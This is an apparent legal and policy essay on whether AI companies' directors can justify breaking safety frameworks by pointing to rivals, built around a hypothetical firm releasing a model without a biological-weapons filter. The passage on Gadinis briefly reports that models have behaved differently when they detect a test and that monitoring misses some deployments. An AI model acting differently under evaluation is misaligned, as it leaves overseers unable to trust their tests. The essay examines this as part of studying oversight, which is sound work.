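By early December 2026 there was still no agreement to slow down, although Altman, Musk and Amodei had all spoken in favour of doing so. A chief executive can sincerely want a limit and still reject every specific proposal. A deal among American companies would also leave out the developer of GLM-5.3. Anthropic has taken some small steps alone, however. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that, besides delaying its next model, the company will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier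 model to improve later ones. Anthropic believes pacing must be industry-wide, but it evidently thinks it can go a little slower on its own.

The date of a decision therefore matters. In March 2026, a board could have said that its main rivals were not publicly offering limits, although it could still have asked them. By that December, the heads of two leading companies had made such offers in writing, so a board that voted then to break its framework would have had to explain why it didn't respond to them first.

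### Who can check a claim about rivals

The directors' defence depends on facts about other companies, such as how fast they are moving and how careful they are. Some are easy to check. Larkfield could have bought access to Brannock's model and had its own specialists test whether the protections were as weak as stated in the minutes. But Larkfield could not see Brannock's next model or what Brannock would have done with a lead.

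The perplexity figures make this a little easier, because each company can now compare its pretraining progress with the other's. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company for publishing them despite the real disadvantage to itself. However, the figures are self-reported and leave out everything a company achieves after pretraining.

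Outside evaluators could provide better evidence, but the most ambitious attempt so far shows how hard that is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR had the right to disclose any removals. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Even with access to all the evidence, METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it.

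Anthropic said it kept some information out of METR's report to avoid helping other developers go faster. This concern is reasonable and consistent with its argument for slowing the field, but withholding the information means the public cannot see the best evidence of how close the race is. If Anthropic's directors ever defended a breach by pointing to the race, they would be relying on the kind of facts the company had withheld.

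METR has also reviewed how Anthropic assesses risk. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the method behind the company's risk report but agreed that the risk was low. That criticism is useful because the same method might give the wrong answer about a more dangerous model. But even a sound estimate of the danger from Anthropic's models would not establish how dangerous other developers' models are, and the competitive-necessity argument requires both estimates.

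Gadinis, who teaches law at Berkeley, thinks monitoring is the weakest part of Anthropic's governance. He credits the company with writing rules early and explaining how it applies them, including in its decision to hold back Mythos. But he argues that companies often suppress their failures; insiders at Enron, Lehman Brothers and FTX knew about the trouble well before outsiders did. He points out that Anthropic itself warns investors that its models have behaved differently when they detect a test, that its monitoring does not cover every deployment, and that it may lose track of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. He thinks the founders' sincerity and the trust are not enough by themselves, so he wants an independent evaluator as well.

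If Larkfield had had such an evaluator in March, the evaluator could have confirmed that the filter needed another four months and that important customers were threatening to leave. It could also have told the board whether anyone had tried a limited release. Without access to Brannock's laboratory, though, it would have had to guess, like the directors, whether Brannock was about to pull ahead or had nothing else ready. An evaluator working inside both companies might know, which is one advantage of Amodei's proposal that every frontier developer should host evaluators. But Brannock would have to let the evaluator tell Larkfield's board, and a company that is behind has good reason to keep that secret.

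## How safety frameworks now provide for what rivals do

Larkfield had promised its filter without mentioning other companies, so its directors were excusing a breach when they pointed to Brannock. Some real developers have written a version of this excuse into their frameworks, so the protection they promise depends partly on what their rivals do. A company that relaxes a safeguard as such a clause allows has not breached its framework. A claimant then has to show either that the company did not meet the clause's terms or that it betrayed its mission by adopting them.

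### From a promise to pause to a footnote

Anthropic's first framework, published in September 2023, defined capability levels and the protections each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. It was promising to limit absolute risk, the chance of severe harm from its own models, regardless of what other developers did. By that standard, Larkfield could not have justified skipping the filter by pointing to Brannock's launch.

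Anthropic did allow for exceptions in extreme cases. In the 2023 version, it could imagine loosening its restrictions in an emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments. A footnote in the October 2024 version covered a case closer to Larkfield's. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because doing so would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

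That footnote relied on the idea of marginal risk, the risk a developer's models add to the risk already posed by other developers' models. If Brannock's model already gives a terrorist all the help he needs, Larkfield's may pose little marginal risk, even though its absolute risk is high.

### OpenAI's four conditions

In April 2025, OpenAI added a separate section on marginal risk to its *Preparedness Framework*. The framework covers severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promises not to release a model with "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of such harm. In biology, a model counts as High if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known threat, a threshold close to Larkfield's.

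OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, so a model doesn't fall below the threshold just because a rival has released one that gives the same help. The rival's release matters only under the competitor clause, which applies when another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it may then adjust its own requirements, on four conditions:

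- It rigorously confirms that the risk landscape has actually changed.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making an adjustment.
- It assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Larkfield's directors argued that Brannock had already made a dangerous ability available, and that Brannock would take the lead if Larkfield waited. OpenAI's clause covers only the first argument. It does not let OpenAI lower its requirements merely because a rival is ahead or about to launch.

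If Larkfield had copied the clause into its framework before March, the directors might have been allowed to release the model early. But they would have had to test Brannock's model themselves, which would have taken days rather than months because it was already on sale. They would also have had to tell the public that Larkfield was lowering its requirements, and the minutes record no plan to do so.

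It is harder to say whether the release would have meaningfully increased the overall risk. Suppose Brannock's model alone creates a 1% chance of a biological attack this year, and Larkfield's unfiltered model raises it to 1.1%. If ten companies each added that much, the chance would double to 2%, even though the directors of each company, including Larkfield, could call their own increase too small to matter. Glover's bandits made the same mistake of ignoring their combined effect when each took a single bean from every bowl. OpenAI's published summary of the clause gives no figure for a meaningful increase.

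Larkfield would probably have failed the requirement to stay more protective than its rival, since without the filter its model may be no safer than Brannock's on biological weapons. The directors could have looked for a compromise between keeping the filter and dropping it, such as a cruder filter, identity checks or human review of suspicious conversations, as long as it left Larkfield's model safer than Brannock's.

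That requirement also limits how far companies can push each other to relax their safeguards, though the limit can be low. If Larkfield's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and Brannock's block 60%, Larkfield could relax to 61%. Brannock could not use the same clause to go lower, because Larkfield would still be more careful. But if a third company released a comparable model that blocked only 30%, Larkfield and Brannock could both drop to 31%. If every developer adopted such a clause, the least careful one would set the minimum for the rest, unless they took the condition about overall risk seriously.

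Google DeepMind's provision was looser than OpenAI's and had no comparable list of conditions. Google DeepMind described the safeguards in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of the same month, which OpenAI credits as an influence on its own criteria, used a test of whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival's model already enabled the same thing, Meta could argue that its own no longer did so uniquely, so it would have little need for a competitor clause.

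### Anthropic's third version

Anthropic rewrote its framework around the problem of rivals in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic said it could not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

The company described this as a response to a collective action problem, in which each member of a group does what makes sense for itself and the group ends up worse off. It argued that what matters to society is the combined risk from all developers. Version 3.4, which took effect in July and which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December, still contains the warning about a careful developer pausing alone and the admission that this situation "has not yet arisen". The competitive-necessity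 argument, a footnote in 2024, had become the reason for the framework's whole design.

Even so, Larkfield's filter is the kind of safeguard that Anthropic plans to keep regardless of what its rivals do. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree make biological or chemical weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For these models, Anthropic says it will keep filters at least as robust as its original ones, control who is exempt from them, and continue testing whether people can get around them. A company that had adopted this text and released such a model without a filter would be departing from its stated plan, whatever Brannock had done.

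It is less clear whether the company would also be breaking a promise. Anthropic calls these measures plans and says its table of them only summarises commitments made elsewhere. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, and once a report describes a safeguard, the company must either keep to the description or track and report noteworthy deviations. It also says it should try hard not to let lasting changes, "as opposed to temporary" ones, raise the risk significantly. A board could therefore argue that four months without a filter was a temporary deviation, which the company only had to report.

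### When Anthropic relies on marginal risk

In a risk report, Anthropic has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of the policy, approve the report and then share it with the board and the LTBT. The company has to do more if it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk. The report must then also cover:

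- how the abilities and safeguards of Anthropic's current and future models compare with those of its competitors;
- how those comparisons affected its assessment of the risk;
- any benefits of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier, including benefits to its mission, safety research and policy work;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation, including its dealings with policymakers and other developers.

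If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, Anthropic's board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the report. Kevin Frazier had seen no explicit requirement for release decisions to go to the board. This rule comes close to one, but only for this kind of decision.

The last item on the list resembles Soares's view that a company that feels forced to race should do everything it can to change the circumstances. Anthropic promises to describe what it has tried, but doesn't promise to succeed. Under the same commitment, Larkfield's directors would have had few such efforts to describe.

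A board could probably avoid these duties if it wanted to. It must do extra analysis only if it concludes that industry-wide risk is high, and it needs no joint approval if it says that marginal risk played only a minor part. The approval also applies to the risk report, which Anthropic doesn't publish with every new model, so the policy leaves some doubt about whether the board and the trust must agree before a launch.

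A company that can honestly say its own models are safe enough does not need to argue that a rival would be less careful. Anthropic seems to have been in that position on one of its most serious risks, that of AI speeding up its own development. It judged the catastrophic risk from its July 2026 models to be low, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed.

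Joint approval is also worth less if someone can override the trust, and Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees can do so together. Still, if the trustees refused to approve a report, the founders would have to push the decision through openly, and the refusal would give a claimant useful evidence.

### What Anthropic promises in particular situations

An appendix to version 3.4 lists three situations in which the position of Anthropic's competitors creates a commitment. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

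| Situation | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it commits to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model or will imminently have one, and no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying as needed |
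| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

OpenAI starts with a strict requirement that it may relax when a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic takes on stricter requirements when it is well ahead or its rivals are careful. None of Anthropic's three situations is a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation Larkfield's directors said they were in. Outside the three situations, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, as it would be without a framework.

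The commitment to delay when in the lead fits the competitive-necessity argument, because a company with a significant lead cannot say that a rival is forcing it to proceed. But the commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If its safety work took longer than a rival needed to catch up, Anthropic could proceed before finishing that work.

The appendix became more relevant in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because there are two ways to meet the threshold. Either a model can replace all of Anthropic's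 research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation.

Anthropic relied on the expected doubling. But the commitments in the appendix concern highly capable models, and Anthropic has not said that any particular model is one, so the appendix may not apply yet. Even if it does, the company could probably deny that it has a clear lead, since GPT-6.2 Astra ranked just behind its best model that month. The commitment to match competitors' safeguards would also apply only if Anthropic had strong evidence about the safeguards of every relevant competitor.

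Anthropic nevertheless delayed the pretraining of its next model. It also paused the general release of new advanced models while its safety measures caught up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The appendix does not clearly require steps this cautious, so the company could probably reverse them without breaching its framework.

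### Broken promises and flexible ones

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected to the way Anthropic abandoned its older commitments, writing that the February rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He expected the new version to somewhat influence what Anthropic does, but he considered flexibility its basic design principle and thought its exact wording mattered less than usual.

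Anthropic answers that it always meant the policy to be a "living document", and that a promise made without regard to rivals could leave the world less safe. It had also said, after its first year with the policy, that it needed more flexibility. This is a good answer to someone who objects to any revision of the rules, but a weaker one to someone who joined Anthropic in 2024 because of the promise to pause, which was valuable mainly because it would hold even when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic can fairly add that withdrawing a promise openly is more honest than leaving it in print and breaking it later.

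The wording also matters to people outside the company. GovAI notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. If regulators borrow from what leading companies have agreed to do, a clause one company writes for itself may eventually affect many others.

Max Tegmark chairs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI. He objects to the race itself more than to any clause in a safety framework. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that he and the institute criticised Anthropic in November for racing towards AI that can build itself. Amodei responds with his proposal for legal speed limits and, in the meantime, Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones.

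Häggström had compared Amodei's earlier proposals to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says that, having read about the 14 days, he should have written 85 instead of 50. Fourteen days is a very short wait, but anyone with access to Anthropic's records could check whether the company had kept to it. More rules like this may follow, since Anthropic plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

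### Why a stated condition is easier to test

Anthropic's 2023 policy required model tests every three months, and in October 2024 the company reported that it had finished one round three days late. It considered the risk minimal, but the fixed schedule let it measure the lapse. There is no comparable way to measure how far a company has fallen short of benefiting humanity.

To test the directors' claim that Larkfield's release served humanity, a judge has to work out what would have happened without it, which the directors themselves could only guess. If the framework required Larkfield to announce that it was lowering its safeguards, the judge needs only to look at what Larkfield published to see whether it complied. Whether Larkfield got a required approval is about as easy to check.

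Skipping a condition also makes the excuse less convincing. Competition may explain why Larkfield could not wait four months for a filter, but it does not explain well why Larkfield failed to test Brannock's model or publish a short notice, which would have taken a few days at most.

Some of the conditions are much vaguer than a deadline. OpenAI has to decide what counts as a meaningful increase in risk, and Anthropic has to decide what counts as strong evidence about a competitor. Even a numerical threshold may leave room for doubt. Zinner reports that in August Anthropic estimated that its AI progress had accelerated by less than the threshold factor of 2. METR calculated that the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97.

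That gap is small. Anthropic's policy defines a doubling as two normal years' progress in one year, so a developer whose models normally improve ninefold in a year would instead improve them 81-fold. At a factor of 1.97, they would improve about 76-fold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Readers of the public report could not have done METR's calculation themselves.

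Anthropic had also revised its definition of this threshold in April and July, and it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision excluded cases in which AI greatly speeds up research but the overall pace of progress stays constant or slows. This may well be a sensible correction, but a claimant now has to check which definition was in force on the day of the decision. The same applies to OpenAI's framework, which the company promised in August to update.

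A board can also change a condition that it does not want to meet. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them in consultation with the LTBT. The company must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect, so a board could in principle amend the policy and release a model on the same day. If Larkfield had done this, it would not have breached its framework. But it would have had to publish a record of the change, and anyone could have seen that it dropped a safeguard in the week its rival launched.

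Anthropic has also promised to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it follows the policy's main procedural commitments. The reviewers could check whether the board and the trust had approved a risk report when the policy required it, but they will not judge whether Anthropic's decisions turned out well. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board receives quarterly updates on those reports.

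Directors who had met every condition would be in a much better position than Larkfield's directors. They could show a court the test of the rival's model, the public notice and the signed approvals. A claimant would then have to argue that adopting the clause itself betrayed the company's mission, which would mean arguing again about what benefits humanity.

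## Why many lawyers expect such claims to fail

Many lawyers would expect Larkfield's directors to win, even though the directors broke their own framework and had no competitor clause to rely on. The directors blamed a rival model for the breach but had apparently not tested it.

On this pessimistic view, Delaware law lets few people sue, gives the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) wide discretion, and requires the claimant to prove things that nobody can know. If the board has also recorded its view that rivals' conduct made the release good for humanity, the claim is close to unwinnable unless the claimant can show bad faith, a conflict of interest or a breach of the law.

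### Who can sue

Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, shareholders can sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's balancing duty only if together they own at least 2% of its shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, so a hundred people with 241 shares each could sue together.

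The threshold is much higher for a private company. If Larkfield is private and worth $50 billion, a claimant would need to own $1 billion of its stock. Founders, large funds and corporate partners might own that much, but most of them would profit from an early release.

Smaller shareholders may once have been able to avoid this threshold by bringing another kind of suit. Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), an older version of the section, covered only derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf. The current Delaware Code applies the threshold to every kind of suit, including individual ones. A derivative claimant must also have owned shares when the directors made the decision, so a campaigner who first bought shares after hearing about Larkfield's release could not bring a derivative suit over it.

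The public can't use this law. Under section 365, directors owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit. Although Larkfield's charter commits it to benefiting humanity, a member of the public who fears a biological attack has no right to enforce the charter. Someone hurt in an attack might sue Larkfield for the injury, but that claim would fall under different rules.

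Anthropic's trustees probably could not bring a balancing claim either. Ortutay explains that the LTBT votes through a single share, which has no economic rights and which it cannot sell. That share falls below both the 2% and the $2 million ownership thresholds for bringing such a claim.

The OpenAI Foundation owns enough of OpenAI Group to sue, but most of its directors also sit on the Group's board, so they would be suing themselves. That leaves the attorneys general, who can enforce a charitable purpose without owning shares but have many other charities to supervise. California's Supreme Court recognised this difficulty in 1964, when it let other people with a special interest in a charity sue. In *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, a federal judge ruled that a donor can have such an interest. Larkfield is an ordinary PBC with investors rather than donors, so this ruling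 would not help anyone sue it.

### How much freedom section 365 gives directors

Section 365 requires a PBC's directors to balance three interests but sets no minimum weight for any of them. Larkfield's directors could therefore concede that the release was slightly bad for humanity and argue that the gain to shareholders and customers outweighed this. OpenAI Group's directors could not make that argument about a safety decision, because they may consider only the mission when making one.

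This freedom is partly meant to let directors turn down money. Gadinis gave Ortutay the example of Twitter in 2022. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth that the directors had a duty to sell, even if they believed he was the wrong person to police a public forum. Directors of a PBC could have taken that worry into account. But the same discretion also lets directors decide that making money serves the mission.

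The section then protects directors with a safe harbour, a set of conditions that guarantees they have done their duty. A balancing decision satisfies a director's duties to the company and its shareholders if:

- the director was informed;
- the director was disinterested;
- the decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

Larkfield's directors knew that the model had crossed the danger threshold, that the filter needed four more months and that their head of safety wanted to wait. The advice they rejected helps them, because it shows that they had heard the case against releasing. They also look disinterested, since owning shares in a PBC does not by itself create a conflict of interest. The claimant has to show that no sensible person could support the release, and the two votes against it are not enough to establish that.

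### The first Delaware ruling

Delaware has allowed public benefit corporations (PBCs) since 2013. Nearly two dozen now trade publicly or plan to, according to the law firm Weil, but there are still very few cases about their directors' duties. In July 2026, the Court of Chancery issued its first decision addressing PBCs (*Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026), which Greco and Guarnera call a landmark.

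The company, MPower, lends money to international students. In January 2025 it had less cash than its loan agreements required. Two of its lenders offered $20 million on terms that would raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. According to the complaint, MPower's chief executive and one of its lawyers wanted shareholders to vote on the deal, and holders of more than half the shares objected to it. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal without a vote, and investors with nearly 30% of the shares sued.

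In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, the judge, Cook (2026), dismissed the case without a trial. Cook held that claimants must allege facts that take the directors outside the safe harbour. Under the usual test, directors are uninformed only if they were grossly negligent, which in Delaware means something close to recklessness. Cook read the third condition as a test for waste, an extreme kind of bad bargain in which a company would "literally have to get nothing whatsoever for what it gave". MPower, by contrast, had received cash it badly needed.

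Larkfield's directors would easily pass that test, because the release brought in customers and revenue. But waste is a strange test for a decision about public safety, since it measures only what the company received, not what happened to everyone else. Cook was ruling on a loan, and a judge ruling on a dangerous release might give more weight to the words "ordinary, sound judgment".

The MPower case was also easy to decide. The investors conceded that the committee was independent and that they had no evidence of gross negligence. They complained about the dilution of their shares, and didn't argue that the directors had failed to balance anything until a later brief, when it was too late to add a new allegation. Cook pointed out that they could have asked to inspect the company's records before suing. Delaware's courts therefore seem never to have decided, on the evidence, whether a PBC's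 directors balanced the three interests properly. A claimant who obtained Larkfield's minutes before suing, and complained about the public benefit from the start, would be better prepared than MPower's investors.

Such a claimant might gain little even by winning. Delaware allows a company's charter to protect directors from paying damages for carelessness. Under section 365, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for this purpose if there was no conflict of interest, unless the charter says otherwise. If Larkfield's charter has the usual protection, its directors would probably pay no damages.

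The claimant could instead ask the court to order Larkfield to withdraw the model until the filter was ready. But the Court of Chancery refused to speed up the MPower case and took nearly a year to dismiss it. Larkfield's filter was due in four months, so a lawsuit on the normal schedule would probably end long after the order had become pointless.

### Why rivals make such a useful reason

After the MPower ruling, the law firms Akerman and Wachtell Lipton gave PBC boards the same advice as Greco and Guarnera, which was to record how they considered each interest. Larkfield's board largely did this with one sentence in its minutes about what would happen if Brannock took the lead.

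An appeal to rivals especially helps directors because it makes the three interests appear to agree. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test of a PBC comes when the public benefit becomes costly. Larkfield's directors say it never did, because the release kept customers, brought in revenue and stopped a careless company from taking the lead. On their account, there was no conflict between profit and mission for a judge to examine.

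Kreps also asked whether competition, particularly from openly available Chinese models that will probably answer anything, might lead Anthropic and OpenAI to rethink their guardrails. If it did, their directors could cite that competition as their legal justification.

The argument is also respectable enough to satisfy the third condition. Altman used a version of it when he proposed OpenAI to Musk, Anthropic's safety framework includes another, and Saunders, a critic of the race, allows that racing can sometimes be right. A claimant can object that Larkfield should have tried a limited release, or that it could have waited four months without losing its place. These are good reasons to think the board was wrong, but section 365 protects directors whose mistake a sensible person might have made.

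Nearly every AI company can make the same argument, because all but the least careful have a less careful rival to point to. Even the least careful company's directors may sincerely believe that someone else is worse. If courts accept the argument whenever a board writes it down, the balancing duty will restrain companies least when competition is fiercest, which is also when they are most tempted to skip a safeguard.

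### A purpose without a measure

Suppose a judge does ask whether Larkfield's release benefited humanity. The charter does not specify a period, a measure or a baseline for comparison.

The release looks bad over the four months without a filter, because more people could get help with a biological weapon, but it might look good over twenty years if it kept a fairly careful company in the lead. The judgment also depends on what is measured. The same model might help one person plan an attack and another develop a vaccine, and the charter provides no way to weigh that harm against that benefit.

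The baseline alone can reverse the answer. In the earlier illustration, with its invented figures, the risk of catastrophe was 19% if Larkfield released its model without the filter. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the judge compares it with:

| Baseline | Risk of catastrophe | Effect of the release |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield had never entered the race | 20% | 1 point lower |
| Larkfield waited and lost a little ground | 18.5% | Half a point higher |
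| Larkfield waited and lost a lot of ground | 21% | 2 points lower |

The claimant will argue for the second row and the directors for the third. The first row is the least relevant, because the directors were deciding whether to wait rather than whether to found the company. But the phrase "benefit of humanity" does not rule that row out.

Under section 366 of Delaware's corporation law, a PBC must report to its shareholders at least every two years on its public benefit objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, and how well it has done. But the board chooses both the objectives and the standards, and outside certification is optional unless the company's charter or bylaws require it. Larkfield's board could count the scientists who use its model but not the requests for help with weapons.

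Kreps worries that people in Silicon Valley are so convinced they are helping humanity that they may not ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit. The law does little to correct this, because a board that sincerely believes its success is good for everyone can be informed and disinterested in the legal sense without ever considering that it might be mistaken.

The claimant hoped to avoid these problems by using Larkfield's framework as evidence of what the mission required. But the safe harbour does not depend on whether directors followed company policy. The directors can reply that they had new information in March, and the claimant must then argue again about what benefits humanity.

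### Proving what would have happened

To show that the release did harm, the claimant must prove what would have happened if Larkfield had waited. Larkfield holds some of the evidence, such as sales forecasts and messages from customers threatening to leave. A shareholder may be able to inspect the company's records before suing, as Cook noted. But Brannock holds the most important evidence, about what it would have done with a lead, and owning shares in Larkfield gives no right to see it.

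Even after a disaster, a claimant might not be able to prove that leaving out the filter caused it. In the illustration, the omission raised the risk of catastrophe when Larkfield leads from 10% to 12%. If a catastrophe then happened, the chance that the filter would have prevented it would be 2 in 12, or about 17%. Civil courts generally require the claimant to show that causation is more likely than not. The claimant would therefore need more specific evidence, such as logs showing that the attackers had used Larkfield's model to solve a problem they could not otherwise have solved.

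A derivative claim is usually about harm to the company, which is hard to show if there is no disaster, since Larkfield made money from the release. The extra risk fell mostly on outsiders, who have no claim under section 365. The claimant could argue that the release damaged Larkfield's reputation for safety, but would then be asking the court to protect the company's brand rather than humanity.

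### What happened in Musk v. Altman

*Musk v. Altman* is the best-known attempt to hold an AI company to its founding purpose in court. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He sued in August 2024, arguing that its leaders had broken a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit that was supposed to share its technology openly into a closed, profit-making business. His complaint was about OpenAI's structure, not the release of a dangerous model.

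In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial. She called whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Courthouse News reported that, apart from a series of emails, no contract or gift document set out terms. But the judge strongly indicated she would be inclined to stop the conversion if Musk could prove a trust existed, according to Fortune (2025).

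After a hearing in January 2026, the judge made two rulings that could help future claimants. She confirmed that Musk could sue as a donor, even though much of his money had passed through intermediaries. She also rejected OpenAI's argument that the purpose of his gifts was too general to create a trust. A gift for an organisation's general purposes does not create one, but a gift for a specific part of its existing work can, such as a gift to a university for medical research. She left for trial the question of whether Musk had attached the two conditions he alleged, that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and keep its technology open.

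The second ruling weakens the claim that a broad purpose is too vague for a court to enforce, but it would help Larkfield's claimant only a little. A judge can much more easily find out whether an organisation is still a nonprofit or has published its code than whether a release benefited humanity. The ruling also came from one federal trial judge applying California trust law, and Delaware's courts do not have to follow it.

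The trial took three weeks. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). He had three years to sue, so the dispute was about whether he knew, or should have known, about the alleged wrong before August 2021. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it. Chakraborty explains in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* that once the jurors had found both main claims too late, they had to skip every remaining question on the verdict form. They never decided whether a trust existed or whether anyone had broken it.

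OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the finding "substantive" because it meant that Musk had held back his claims to use them against a competitor. That criticism of Musk may be fair, but it does not show that OpenAI kept to its purpose. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said he thought his client would have won if the jury had reached the main question, but the verdict does not support that either.

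OpenAI used a version of the competitive-necessity argument at the trial. According to The Decoder (2026), its lawyers said it had needed to restructure to compete in the expensive race against Google DeepMind. The defence also pointed to the nonprofit's stake in the business, then worth roughly $200 billion, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The jury didn't have to weigh either point, so the verdict was not a victory for the mission defence.

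Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. According to DW, the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing of his lawsuit was a question of fact, and she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. The Ninth Circuit does not seem to have ruled on an appeal by early December 2026. Even if Musk won an appeal, he might only get another trial.

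### Time and money

The case does show how slow and expensive such a lawsuit can be. The verdict came 21 months after the complaint and decided nothing about OpenAI's purpose. At METR's latest rate of AI progress, models' time horizons would double almost six times in that period. Chakraborty lists ten lawyers for Musk's side and sixteen for the defendants. Musk could afford this, but someone who had gathered just enough Anthropic shares to sue would risk legal bills comparable to the whole $2 million stake.

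Musk also had trouble with timing because OpenAI changed gradually. The jury had to choose between several dates, ranging from 2017, when he had suspicions, to 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion. Timing would be easier for a claimant against Larkfield, because the release happened on a known day in March. But if a company had weakened its safety framework through a series of amendments over several years, a claimant might face the same dispute about when the breach happened and when a reasonable person would have noticed it.

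Because lawsuits are difficult, scholars have also looked for other ways to hold AI companies to their promises. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10*, Frazier (2026) and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School discussed what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. They considered Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, its trust, and its unusual classes of shares. The terms of those shares matter because someone who can remove a director doesn't have to prove that the director broke the law.

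Gadinis told Ortutay that the trust cannot control the directors' everyday decisions and might be unable to remove a majority of them if the trustees disagreed with them. He has more hope for the openness that comes with a stock market listing, which he thinks could be as powerful as the other mechanisms in Anthropic's structure. Investors will ask questions, and the company will want to answer, both to earn investors' confidence and to obey securities law.

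This could work against a company whose customers and shareholders care about safety. If Larkfield were listed, an analyst might ask within days why it had released its model without the promised filter, whereas a judge might take a year or more to ask the same question. But investors who mainly wanted growth might welcome the company's explanation.

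## How such claims could succeed

The business judgment rule protects directors who informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest, and a claimant can attack any of these conditions. On this view of the law, which is more hopeful for claimants, the competitive-necessity argument protects a board only if it honestly reached that conclusion after looking at the evidence, and merely recording the argument in the minutes is not enough.

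Larkfield's directors would probably win because nothing in the evidence so far suggests that they were reckless or dishonest, or that they knowingly broke the law. Their position changes a good deal if we alter one fact at a time.

### If nobody had looked at the rival

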